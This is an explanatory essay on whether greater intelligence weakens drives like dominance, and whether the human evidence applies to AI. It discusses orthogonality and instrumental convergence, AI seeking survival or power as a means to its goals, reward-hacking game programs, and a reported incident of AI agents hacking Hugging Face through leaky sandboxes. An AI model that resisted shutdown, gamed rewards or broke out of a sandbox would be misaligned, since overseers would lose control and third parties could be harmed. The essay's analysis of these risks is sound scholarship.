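# Does greater intelligence weaken biological drives? The human evidence and how far it applies to AI

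## What the argument says and the terms it needs

According to the argument from human experience, an artificial intelligence (AI) much smarter than any human ought to be peaceful. The premise is that more intelligent people seem less ruled by the drives that evolution left in humans, in particular aggression, the hunger for rank and the urge to reproduce. If intelligence weakens those drives in humans, the argument goes, it should weaken them in machines too. Whether this is right matters because one of the main fears about advanced AI is that it would try to take power from the people who built it.

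In its shortest form, from Thompson (2025), in *Solace*, the thought is that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be". Thompson advises on AI and used to chair the committee for gifted families at Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, and the essay goes straight from gifted children to language models. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Smarter humans are less aggressive, seek dominance less and have fewer children.
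2. Their intelligence causes this.
3. The same cause would act in an artificial mind.
4. Therefore a very capable AI would drop such drives.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Premise 1 covers three drives that don't necessarily weaken together. More intelligent people might commit fewer assaults but want rank just as much. Premise 2 is false if something else, such as a safe and well-off childhood, produces both the high test scores and the calm behaviour.

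Premise 3 fails if intelligence tames drives only in a creature with a particular make-up, for instance one that already has some sympathy for its reasoning to work on. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a 2025 book about extinction risk from AI, makes roughly this objection. It treats the human pattern as "a contingent fact about us". Its example is a machine with one overriding goal, to make tiny titanium cubes. Coming to care about friendship would yield no extra cubes, so greater intelligence would only make the machine better at making them. Real systems will probably be less simple than this, but the example shows that premise 3 needs its own argument.

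The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. A drive can weaken without disappearing, and the human evidence covers a narrow range of ability, so applying it to a mind far outside that range requires extrapolation.

### Drives and goals

A drive is a built-in disposition to want things such as food, sex, rank or safety, and it does not depend on reasoning. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. Money is an instrumental goal for most people. Survival is both kinds of goal for humans, who value it for itself and need it for everything else they plan to do.

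Writers on AI often blur these terms. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used the name "basic drives" for tendencies he expected in any advanced AI, including self-protection. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objects that the word "drive" suggests an urge that is felt and can sometimes be resisted through willpower. A typical person has no drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it because not doing it causes trouble that interferes with their other aims. Similarly, a machine with no drive to survive could still protect itself because being destroyed would interfere with its other aims.

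### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In research on humans, intelligence usually means what IQ tests measure. The French psychologist Alfred Binet made the first modern test in 1905. It had thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and he compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age. Modern IQ scores still show how a person compares with other people. Test-makers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually set the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) at 15, so a score of 130 is higher than about 98 percent of the comparison group. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) consider a relative score a poor fit for machines, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology.

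Drawing on ten definitions by psychologists and other experts, they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", without specifying the goals. In their formal version, the agent is given its goal from outside through a reward signal, much as a trainer guides a dog with food. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in nearly the same way, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

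Premise 1 uses "intelligence" to mean what IQ tests measure, while the conclusion uses it to mean skill at reaching goals. If the word means IQ throughout, the conclusion hardly makes sense, because a machine has no natural place in a ranking of humans. If it means skill at reaching goals throughout, premise 1 loses its obvious appeal, because more of that skill in a person who badly wants to dominate others should produce more domination. The argument sounds strongest when readers don't notice that the meaning has changed.

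A table in Thompson's essay shows how easily this happens. It gives an IQ and a score on the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire about moral dilemmas, for gifted children and language models side by side. OpenAI's GPT-4 appears with an IQ of 155 and an ethics score of 55.7, above a child with an IQ of 170 and an ethics score of 50. At a glance this is one trend that runs through children and machines alike. But the older model GPT-3 and the average university student both have an IQ of 115 in the table, and their ethics scores are 29.8 and 44.1. The same IQ goes with quite different results depending on what kind of mind it belongs to. (The machine IQs are rough estimates, as Thompson notes, and a questionnaire about dilemmas does not measure anyone's aggression in the first place.)

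In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving human tests to AI with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. A test measures the same trait in two groups only if members of both who have the same true level of the trait give the same spread of answers. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and write it as F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), meaning that the distribution F of answers X depends on the trait ξ and, once that is fixed, not on the group g. For example, personality questionnaires mix statements with their opposites, so a language model that picks the same option every time scores in the middle of the scale. The average human also scores there, but the two scores mean different things.

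Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, makes the general point that if "more intelligent" means one thing when comparing two people and another when comparing two AI systems, the phrase refers to two different concepts. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that IQ predicts success in school and other demanding pursuits, so within humans it plausibly tracks some of the broader skill that the conclusion is about. The defender then has to show that this part of the skill, and not something else that accompanies a high score, weakens people's drives.

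### Four ways for a drive to weaken

"Weaker" is as ambiguous as "intelligent". For example, a surgeon named Ruth has, as far as her colleagues know, always hoped to run her department. The hospital director gives the post to a rival, whom Ruth congratulates warmly at the next meeting.

She may be furious and hiding it. The urge is at full strength, but something holds it back, maybe good manners or a quick calculation that making a scene would hurt her. This is inhibition, and it lasts only as long as whatever restrains the urge.

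Perhaps she wants rank as much as ever and has found better ways to get it. Ten years ago she got her way by shouting at junior doctors. Now she publishes, does favours and sits on the right committees, and she expects to get the next vacancy.

Or she has given it up as a goal. She saw what the job did to two heads of department, thought about how she wanted to spend her fifties, and would now turn the post down.

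She likes operating on people, and it is also possible that she never had the ambition her colleagues assumed she had.

To an observer, Ruth looks the same in all four cases. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether she would take the post if it had no downsides for her. She would take it if she were keeping quiet about what she wants or had found a better means of getting it. She would decline if she had given up the goal or never had it, and those two cases differ only in her past.

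The argument's conclusion is about giving up a drive. The human data are mostly about behaviour, such as convictions, incomes and numbers of children, and behaviour alone rarely shows which of the four is happening. A low conviction rate among intelligent people could equally well mean that they have given up the drive, that they inhibit it, or that they get what they want legally. The distinction matters a great deal for machines. A system that only inhibits a drive is safe only while its reasons for doing so last, and intelligence makes a system more dangerous if it has found better ways to satisfy the drive.

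### Reading a correlation

Much of the human evidence comes as correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures move together. Zero means no straight-line relation, and a minus sign means one measure tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two have in common, so an r of 0.5 means they share 0.25, or a quarter (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025, *Meaningful Associations Redux*). By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

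The squared figure can make a real pattern look negligible. In a sample of sixty 19-year-olds that Dick and colleagues use as an illustration, sex and height correlate at 0.40. The square is 0.16, yet a young man picked at random has a 72 percent chance of being taller than a young woman picked at random. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* warns about this and notes that even an r of 0.05, which explains almost nothing about a single event, can have consequences that add up over time. If IQ and violence correlated at, say, −0.2, they would share 4 percent of their variation. That would be very little help in predicting whether a particular clever person is dangerous, but the pattern could still show up in a city's crime figures. No value of r establishes premise 2, because a correlation does not show what causes what.

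### How developers make a language model

The later evidence about AI concerns language models, which are programs that produce text. Developers make them in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, they train the model to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of data, most of it text written by humans. In post-training, they adjust the model, in large part by rewarding outputs they like and penalising outputs they don't. The reward sometimes follows human preferences, and for tasks such as mathematics and programming it can depend on whether the answer is correct. Developers also train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

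Neither stage involves hormones, mates or natural selection, but human text is full of people with drives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a model that had gone through pre-training only. In a story the model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, but David secretly wants the post and writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what David wants. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate a huge cast of characters like David, and that post-training then refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is even partly right, a machine that never evolved can still show rivalry and ambition in its behaviour. Rewards can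 also produce such behaviour, because training strengthens whatever earns reward, including behaviour the developers did not intend.

### Three positions

Much of the dispute draws on two claims by Bostrom. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will share instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring resources.

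People who accept the argument from human experience believe that intelligence improves what a mind wants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the best-known of them, argues in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that education has improved people's goals as well as their means of reaching them. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues instead that drives come from evolution and have nothing to do with intelligence, so a machine that never evolved has no urge to dominate anyone. Bostrom argues that any capable agent will seek resources and survival because they help with nearly any goal, so a machine can pursue power without having a drive for it.

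The two reassuring positions, though easy to confuse, contradict each other and can't be combined. In one, the urge to dominate weakens as intelligence increases, while in the other the two are unrelated. Suppose a language model picks up this urge from human text. If the first position is right, the urge should fade as the model becomes more capable. If the second is right, greater capability leaves the urge unchanged and makes the model better at satisfying it.

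Both ideas nonetheless appear in the same Scientific American essay. Its main claim is that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". A few paragraphs later it adds, without data, that people who seek positions of power "are rarely the smartest among us", which is an inverse link. Someone could try to reconcile the two by proposing that intelligence changes how people manage a drive but not the drive itself. In Ruth's terms, that is inhibition or better means, and neither establishes the argument's conclusion that a very capable AI would drop the drive.

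## The view that intelligence improves what a mind wants

Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing except paperclips. He points out that some people with an IQ of 180 have mastered philosophy, literature and science and now mostly care about heroin. But he doesn't expect a brilliant mind to have such a wretched goal by default. When intelligence and goals are that badly mismatched, he writes, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart".

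Aaronson calls his position the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a joke about geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at 90 degrees. Statisticians can draw two measures as arrows, with the correlation (r) equal to the cosine of the angle between them. The correlation is zero at 90 degrees, about 0.17 at 80 and 0.5 at 60. Aaronson gives no figure, but a pretty large angle under 90 degrees would mean that smarter minds tend to want better things, with plenty of exceptions.

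### Possible in principle or likely in practice

Bostrom worded the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which levels of intelligence and goals could "in principle" be combined, and so about which minds can exist. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) words it as a claim that skill at planning, however great, doesn't by itself guarantee that an AI will want human welfare, or anything else in particular, for its own sake.

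The arguments for the orthogonality thesis concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. A combination can be possible but very unlikely, like a seven-foot jockey. The arguments therefore don't support the stronger claim that many readers take the thesis to make, which is that intelligence and goals are unrelated, so you can't infer anything about what a machine wants from how smart it is. The name encourages this reading because "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics.

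Aaronson rejects only what he calls the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis, so he and Bostrom can both be right. Their real disagreement is about how often a very capable system will have bad goals, given the ways people actually build AI. Even if smarter systems usually want better things, one exception with enough power could still do enormous damage.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Aaronson and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they separate intelligence from values completely. It argues that organisms learn what they need to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values from the start. This is plausible for animals, but it is less clear what it implies for a machine that never had to stay alive. Values that serve survival are also not obviously peaceful.

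### Whether education changes goals

Aaronson's argument against the practical version of orthogonality starts from what education has done to people. If that version were true, he argues, knowledge would only make people better at getting whatever they already wanted. He credits it with better goals too, and through them with wider empathy, the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. (He admits exceptions. The world would be better off if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology abroad, had never learned how to build a bomb.)

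The philosopher Peter Singer described a mechanism for this in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Humans evolved to care about relatives and neighbours. But people who live together have to justify themselves to one another, and "because it's good for me" persuades nobody else, so they have to offer reasons that would hold for anyone in the group. It then becomes hard to explain why those reasons should apply only within the group. The psychologist Steven Pinker took up the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he counts the growth of reasoning among the causes of a long decline in violence.

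Singer's mechanism works only in a creature that already cares about somebody and wants others to accept its conduct. Suppose a man who boils lobsters alive reads that they probably feel pain. If he dislikes causing pain, he will change how he cooks, but otherwise the information alone won't change what he does. The man who changes has the same final goal as before and has only learned what it requires of him, even though his goals seem to have improved.

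Aaronson can therefore accept the practical version of orthogonality and keep his faith in education. Education can make people behave much better without changing their final goals, provided that most of them start with some sympathy. It may sometimes change final goals too, but we can't tell from the history of abolition which of the two happened. The difference matters a great deal for a machine, though it hardly matters for humans, who nearly all have some sympathy already. Pinker himself treats a machine's goals as separate from its intelligence when he writes about AI.

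### The Second World War as a test

Aaronson also calls the war "a gargantuan, civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". He says the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people. He lists Szilard, von Neumann, Fermi, Turing and many others who built weapons or broke codes for the Allies. He considers most of the Nazis with doctorates and professorships second-raters who resented better colleagues, and names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions.

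This view has some merit. Even the philosopher Leonard Dung, who rejects it, grants that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of the people Aaronson cites had little choice. In 1933 the German government dismissed professors with Jewish parents or grandparents, including Hans Bethe, and Fermi left Italy after its race laws threatened his wife. Their opposition to regimes that were persecuting their families is weak evidence about how intelligence affects goals. There were also more exceptions than Aaronson allows. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, supported Hitler in the 1920s. And the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting on land in Europe.

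Many of the men who ran Nazi Germany were also intelligent. Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the Nuremberg prison, gave IQ tests to 21 of the leaders on trial and published the scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). Scores ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht, whom the court acquitted. Hermann Göring scored 138. The average was 128, higher than about 97 percent of people score. Eight of the fifteen officials who coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews at the Wannsee Conference in January 1942 had doctorates.

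These figures don't rule out a tendency for intelligence to improve goals, because people who reach high office are usually clever under any government. They do show that highly intelligent, well-educated people can have goals as bad as any in history. A defender could answer that the improvement appears only at the very top, among people like Einstein, but then the evidence is a few dozen physicists, many of whom had their own reason to oppose Hitler because he would have killed them. Data on violence in whole populations are a better test, and the section "Intelligence and violence among humans" covers them.

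### Gifted children

Thompson relies instead on studies of gifted children. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman began a long-term study of more than 1,500 children with high IQs. Thompson reports that Terman's nine-year-olds scored like ordinary fourteen-year-olds on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability. Later researchers who studied children with IQs of 160 and up described them as unusually truthful and compassionate.

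According to Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, most of the earlier studies recruited gifted children from programmes for the gifted, usually after a teacher had nominated them, and many never measured intelligence. If teachers tend to nominate bright children who are also considerate, a link between giftedness and morality will appear even if intelligence has nothing to do with it. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (Fair and Fasko, 2025), a review of the research since 1941, raises the same two problems with how researchers selected participants and determined intelligence.

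Beißert and Hasselhorn gave a non-verbal reasoning test to 129 German children aged six to eight, about half of them from gifted programmes. Each child heard four stories about ordinary wrongdoing, such as stealing another child's sweets or picking on someone. The interviewer asked whether the act was okay, how the child would feel after doing it, and why. The researchers expected the more intelligent children to give more moral reasons and to feel worse about the wrongdoing, but they found no significant correlation with intelligence for any story.

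This is a single study of young children with IQs from 82 to 145, so it doesn't cover Thompson's one-in-ten-thousand cases. Several studies of adolescents do find that gifted students reason about morality in more advanced ways. The link may appear later in childhood, or it may depend on the abstract dilemmas those studies mostly used.

Thompson himself discusses an apparent counterexample, Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had an IQ of 167 and killed people with mail bombs. Thompson blames trauma, particularly a hospital stay when Kaczynski was nine months old, and adds that language models should keep their kindness because they don't suffer as humans do. But you can nearly always find something painful in a bad person's childhood, and if trauma explains away every clever person who does harm, no case could count against the theory.

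### GPT-4 and the Defining Issues Test

Thompson's main evidence about machines is GPT-4's score on the Defining Issues Test. The test is based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for law and order at stage 4, to universal principles. In one dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs. The respondent says what Heinz should do, then picks the four most important of twelve considerations and ranks them. Considerations from stages 5 and 6 earn 4, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on their rank, and the tester multiplies the total by ten. Someone whose first and third choices come from those stages scores 10 × (4 + 2) = 60.

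Respondents' answers about what Heinz should do don't affect their scores, so one who would steal the drug and one who wouldn't can get the same score. A respondent who ranks the considerations well but never acts on them can also get that score.

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, gave nine dilemmas to seven models. GPT-4 scored about 56, which is within the range for graduate students (53 to 63) and above the range for college students and average adults (40 to 46). Random answers would average 30.56.

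The study doesn't support Thompson's conclusion that "ethical sophistication emerges naturally from scale". GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 both have 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but GPT-3 did no better than chance and GPT-3.5 scored 47.41, so the difference must come from how OpenAI trained them. GPT-3 couldn't follow the full instructions, and even with a simpler prompt it often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever they were about. Tanmay and colleagues think that training on human feedback made the later models better at following instructions. Llama2-Chat scored higher than GPT-3.5 with only 70 billion parameters.

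The results were also uneven. No model beat chance on two of the nine dilemmas. Thompson praises the models' reasoning about Rajesh, a teacher who can rent a home near his school only if he hides from his vegetarian neighbours that he eats meat. That was one of the dilemmas on which GPT-4 scored badly, and most of the other models did better on it. Tanmay and colleagues warn readers not to take the numbers at face value.

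In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six moral dilemmas to 13 models newer than GPT-4 and had an AI judge sort more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The judge placed about 86 percent in stages 5 and 6, where only about 20 percent of human answers belong. Larger models tended to score higher, but all 13 averaged between 5 and 6, and even the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. If moral reasoning grew with intelligence, we would expect weak models to reason like average adults and only strong ones to reason like moral philosophers. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training for human approval has taught all the models the vocabulary of principled moral reasoning.

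Some mid-sized models gave lofty reasons but then picked an option that fitted stage 3 or 4. The largest reasoning models showed the smallest mismatch between reasons and choices, and a defender of Thompson can fairly count this as mild support. However, both the reasons and the choices are only things a model writes about an imaginary case. The section "How drive-like behaviour changes as language models become more capable" covers tests in which models can act on their reasons.

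### The argument from moral facts

Some philosophers think a superintelligence might have to be good, and their argument doesn't rely on test scores. It makes three assumptions: there are moral facts, as there are mathematical ones (moral realism); a sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them; and anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

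Each part of this view has respectable support. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) reports that in a 2020 survey, 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung expects realists to be less likely than others to be internalists, so the real share is probably lower.

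The first of Dung's two replies is that knowing what is right is different from caring about it. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and yet might have no wish to follow them. If a machine wants only paperclips, discovering that making them is wrong gives it no reason to stop. In a plain-language summary, Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. He has a good reason not to let that goal change, since he might then join the opposing side.

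Ordinary children show that a person can have moral knowledge without the matching motivation. Beißert and Hasselhorn summarise research finding that children younger than seven or eight can explain why stealing is wrong but typically expect the thief to feel good about it.

The second reply is aimed at internalism. Imagine a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no pull to follow any of it. A strict internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that the professor is only using moral words and isn't making genuine moral judgements. Internalism likewise allows for a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine's statement wasn't a moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

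Both replies seem right but incomplete. People do sometimes reconsider what they want for its own sake, and Dung has to explain why a machine wouldn't. One of his suggestions is that human final goals are basic biological drives, and nobody revises the goal of breathing or eating. If so, the argument from human experience is much weaker, because reflection wouldn't change those drives. Hunger strikers still get hungry, and celibate monks may still feel desire, so these apparent counterexamples show people inhibiting a drive rather than losing it.

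The philosopher Peter Railton has a more modest argument that Dung's replies don't fully answer. A mind may use the same abilities to learn to notice what matters morally and what matters for everything else, so that removing one kind of noticing would damage the other. Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If so, morality would be the normal result of building a very intelligent system, although not a necessary one. Dung can repeat that noticing what matters morally isn't the same as caring about it, but this shows only that a very intelligent system could lack morality, while Railton's claim is about what is likely.

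On likelihood, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to collect as much reward as possible. They can choose almost any rule for giving the reward, and the system can become excellent at earning it. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever, with great skill, because this scores more than playing the game. Dung admits that it is an open question whether every reward rule could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some can, intelligence and goals are less independent than the games suggest.

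A morally perfect machine also might not be good for humans. Häggström recalls a case Bostrom discusses, in which pleasure is the only thing that matters morally. A superintelligence would then have reason to rebuild all matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

### One kind of intelligence or two

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard warning about AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true only in its own sense of the word. The first requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a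 small child can decide that losing is the better result. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent player of the board game Go. People who fear AI expect such a player to work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to think so far beyond the board ought also to be able to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled reason to assume it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

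Häggström answers that the machine could consider the thought that some things are more important than winning, but it wouldn't agree. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false statements, and this one is false if the machine measures importance only by the number of games it wins.

The same goes for reflection on goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce, so it should nearly always keep the goal it has. Häggström describes one exception, in which the maximiser switches because a more powerful AI promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips for doing so and threatens to destroy it if it refuses. All of this is instrumental reasoning, so the warning needs only one concept of intelligence.

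Häggström has the better argument if the machine has one stable final goal. But he admits he assumes such goals are possible, which is part of what he set out to defend. Aaronson doubts that powerful AI will have such a goal. One could describe ChatGPT's goal as being helpful and inoffensive, as predicting the next piece of text, as both or as neither. Future systems might likewise have partial goals that shift.

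A system with several loose goals has to deal with conflicts between them, and its goals may change in the process, as people's do. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, suggests that the conflicts might even leave it unable to act. So Müller and Cannon have a point that intelligence could change what this kind of system wants. But the argument doesn't show that the change would be an improvement. For example, a system that wants both to help people and to have influence over them might think carefully and choose influence.

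Häggström, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects, and asks where it can come to rest. It can rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but always ends up at the moral truth if the Tall Order is true. There could also be a limited number of resting places, some good for humans and some terrible, where the starting point determines which one the AI reaches. In that case intelligence would shape goals, but the outcome would still depend on what developers had first trained the system to want.

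### What people expect of a smarter machine

Most people seem to share Aaronson's intuition. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine experiments with about 3,900 participants. In a typical one, people read that a breakthrough had made either a machine called OmegaAI or a man called Tom vastly more intelligent, then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous that machine or man would be.

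In some of the experiments, Myers and Everett told participants to treat intelligence as only the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. They asked separately about moral competence (understanding moral norms and explaining judgements) and moral motivation (wanting to help and to avoid harm). It is reasonable to expect a smarter machine to understand morality better, but participants also expected it to care more. In one experiment, the boost in intelligence raised ratings of moral motivation by about 1.1 standard deviations for the machine and 0.6 for the man. If anything, one would expect a larger increase for the man, since humans at least have an evolved social nature for their intelligence to work on.

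This intuition is common, which helps explain why the argument from human experience persuades people, but its popularity isn't evidence that the argument is right. In the last experiment, participants expected the smarter machine to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

Myers and Everett acknowledge that among current AI systems, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but they attribute this mostly to expensive safety training. If they are right, people who trust a system because it is clever are judging it by the wrong feature, and they will trust a system they shouldn't as soon as someone releases a clever one without that training.

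## The view that drives come from evolution and not from intelligence

Aaronson and Thompson expect a smarter machine to want better things. In a 2019 Scientific American essay, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, are equally hopeful, but because they think intelligence has nothing to do with wanting. In their view, intelligence supplies only the means to a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else, which in animals was natural selection. Creatures that tried to stay alive and reproduce left more descendants than creatures that didn't, and even very simple nervous systems now contain these instincts.

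Zador and LeCun think humans confuse intelligence with the desire for power because of their ancestry. Among violent primates, intelligence helped an individual rise in the group and have more offspring, so we are used to seeing intelligence and the desire for power together. They argue that machines did not evolve through natural selection, which favors animals that defend themselves, so there is no reason to expect machines to have a survival instinct, and people can give intelligent machines whatever goals they like.

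This view is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good or bad goals, so Bostrom warns that a clever machine's goals may not be good, while Zador and LeCun take comfort that they need not be bad. Both inferences are sound. How much to worry depends on how well people can choose a goal and build it into a machine, and on whether the machine would seek survival as a means to that goal, which the next section discusses.

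### Elephants and orangutans

The essay's evidence comes from Asian elephants and orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals on the planet. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females don't seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun infer that seeking dominance is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence".

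Comparing the sexes within a species is useful because it holds intelligence roughly constant. Bull and cow elephants seem about equally intelligent, yet only the bulls regularly fight for rank. So an intelligent animal doesn't automatically want to dominate.

The part about testosterone is weaker. The essay gives no measurements of hormones or intelligence, and male and female elephants differ in many other ways. Female baboons live in strict hierarchies, in which a daughter usually ranks just below her mother, so an interest in rank can't require high male levels of testosterone. But the main argument doesn't depend on the hormone, only on the claim that animals fight for rank where rank has brought their ancestors more offspring.

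These animals show that a strong drive and high intelligence can coexist, but not whether a more intelligent bull elephant fights less than a less intelligent one. To find out whether intelligence weakens a drive, researchers have to compare individuals within a species, as the human studies in later sections do.

### From no drive to a drive to submit

LeCun has defended this position ever since, but it has changed in an important way. *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, by Harrison Dupré, quotes posts in which LeCun noted that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves. He asked why people would feel threatened by leading machines that are smarter than them. Evolution gave humans drives for dominance or submission, he wrote, and AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

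The word "simply" understates a large change in the argument. The 2019 reassurance relied on the absence of a drive, which required no work from anyone. Engineers have to design, install and test a drive to submit, and they could get it wrong.

LeCun returned to the comparison with smart staff in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview about AI in science. He says AI systems will work like "a staff of diligent research assistants", and even if they are better at research than we are, "we will still be their boss". He also compares the relationship to that between a doctoral student and a supervisor, but notes that the student, unlike the AI systems, should eventually become independent.

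Being smarter than someone isn't the same as being in charge of them. (The section "Intelligence, status and wealth among humans" covers whether leaders are less intelligent than the people they lead.) But the comparison leaves out why clever advisers put up with their bosses. They have salaries and careers to protect, the police would stop them if they tried to seize power, and many of them are loyal. Some also take over when they get the chance, as Stalin did after Lenin fell ill in 1922, when Stalin's post was still largely administrative.

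In February 2026, LeCun told a conference near Delhi that humans desire to dominate because they are social animals. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them", and reports that he added that of course we won't. But "only" is too strong, because developers train most of a language model's behavior rather than hardwiring it, and training can produce dispositions that nobody intended.

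Several security incidents that year also involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that LeCun had "zero concerns" about this. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he told her. He said the sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments that should have contained the agents, were to blame because they were leaky and horribly designed.

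Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, had described current systems in much the same way a few days earlier. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he says "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". This alarms him because it means human well-being is not their main concern.

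LeCun may well be right that none of the agents wanted to dominate anyone, but they still hacked Hugging Face. If agents with no urge for power will break into another company's computers while doing a task, then the absence of that urge protects people less than the 2019 essay suggested, and safety depends heavily on the quality of the sandbox.

### What the view concedes

If Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't create drives, their view gives no reason to expect intelligence to remove them either. The argument from human experience then loses the causal link it depends on.

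On this view, intelligence only finds means to goals, so a more intelligent bull elephant would be better at winning fights but no less interested in rank. The evolutionary origin of drives doesn't prove this by itself, since intelligence might be able to weaken drives it didn't create.

So LeCun's position is reassuring only if machines don't acquire an urge for power. They might acquire one from human writing, as discussed in the section "How drive-like behaviour changes as language models become more capable". His critics have focused on two other sources, competition among AI systems and mistakes by their designers.

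### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, challenges the idea that machines have escaped natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection doesn't require genes, sex or death. It requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. AI agents differ in their goals, their knowledge of the world and their skill at planning.
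- **Retention.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse the code, data and designs of successful models, and one model can imitate another.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. Businesses deploy more copies of the agents that serve them best, and rivals imitate those.

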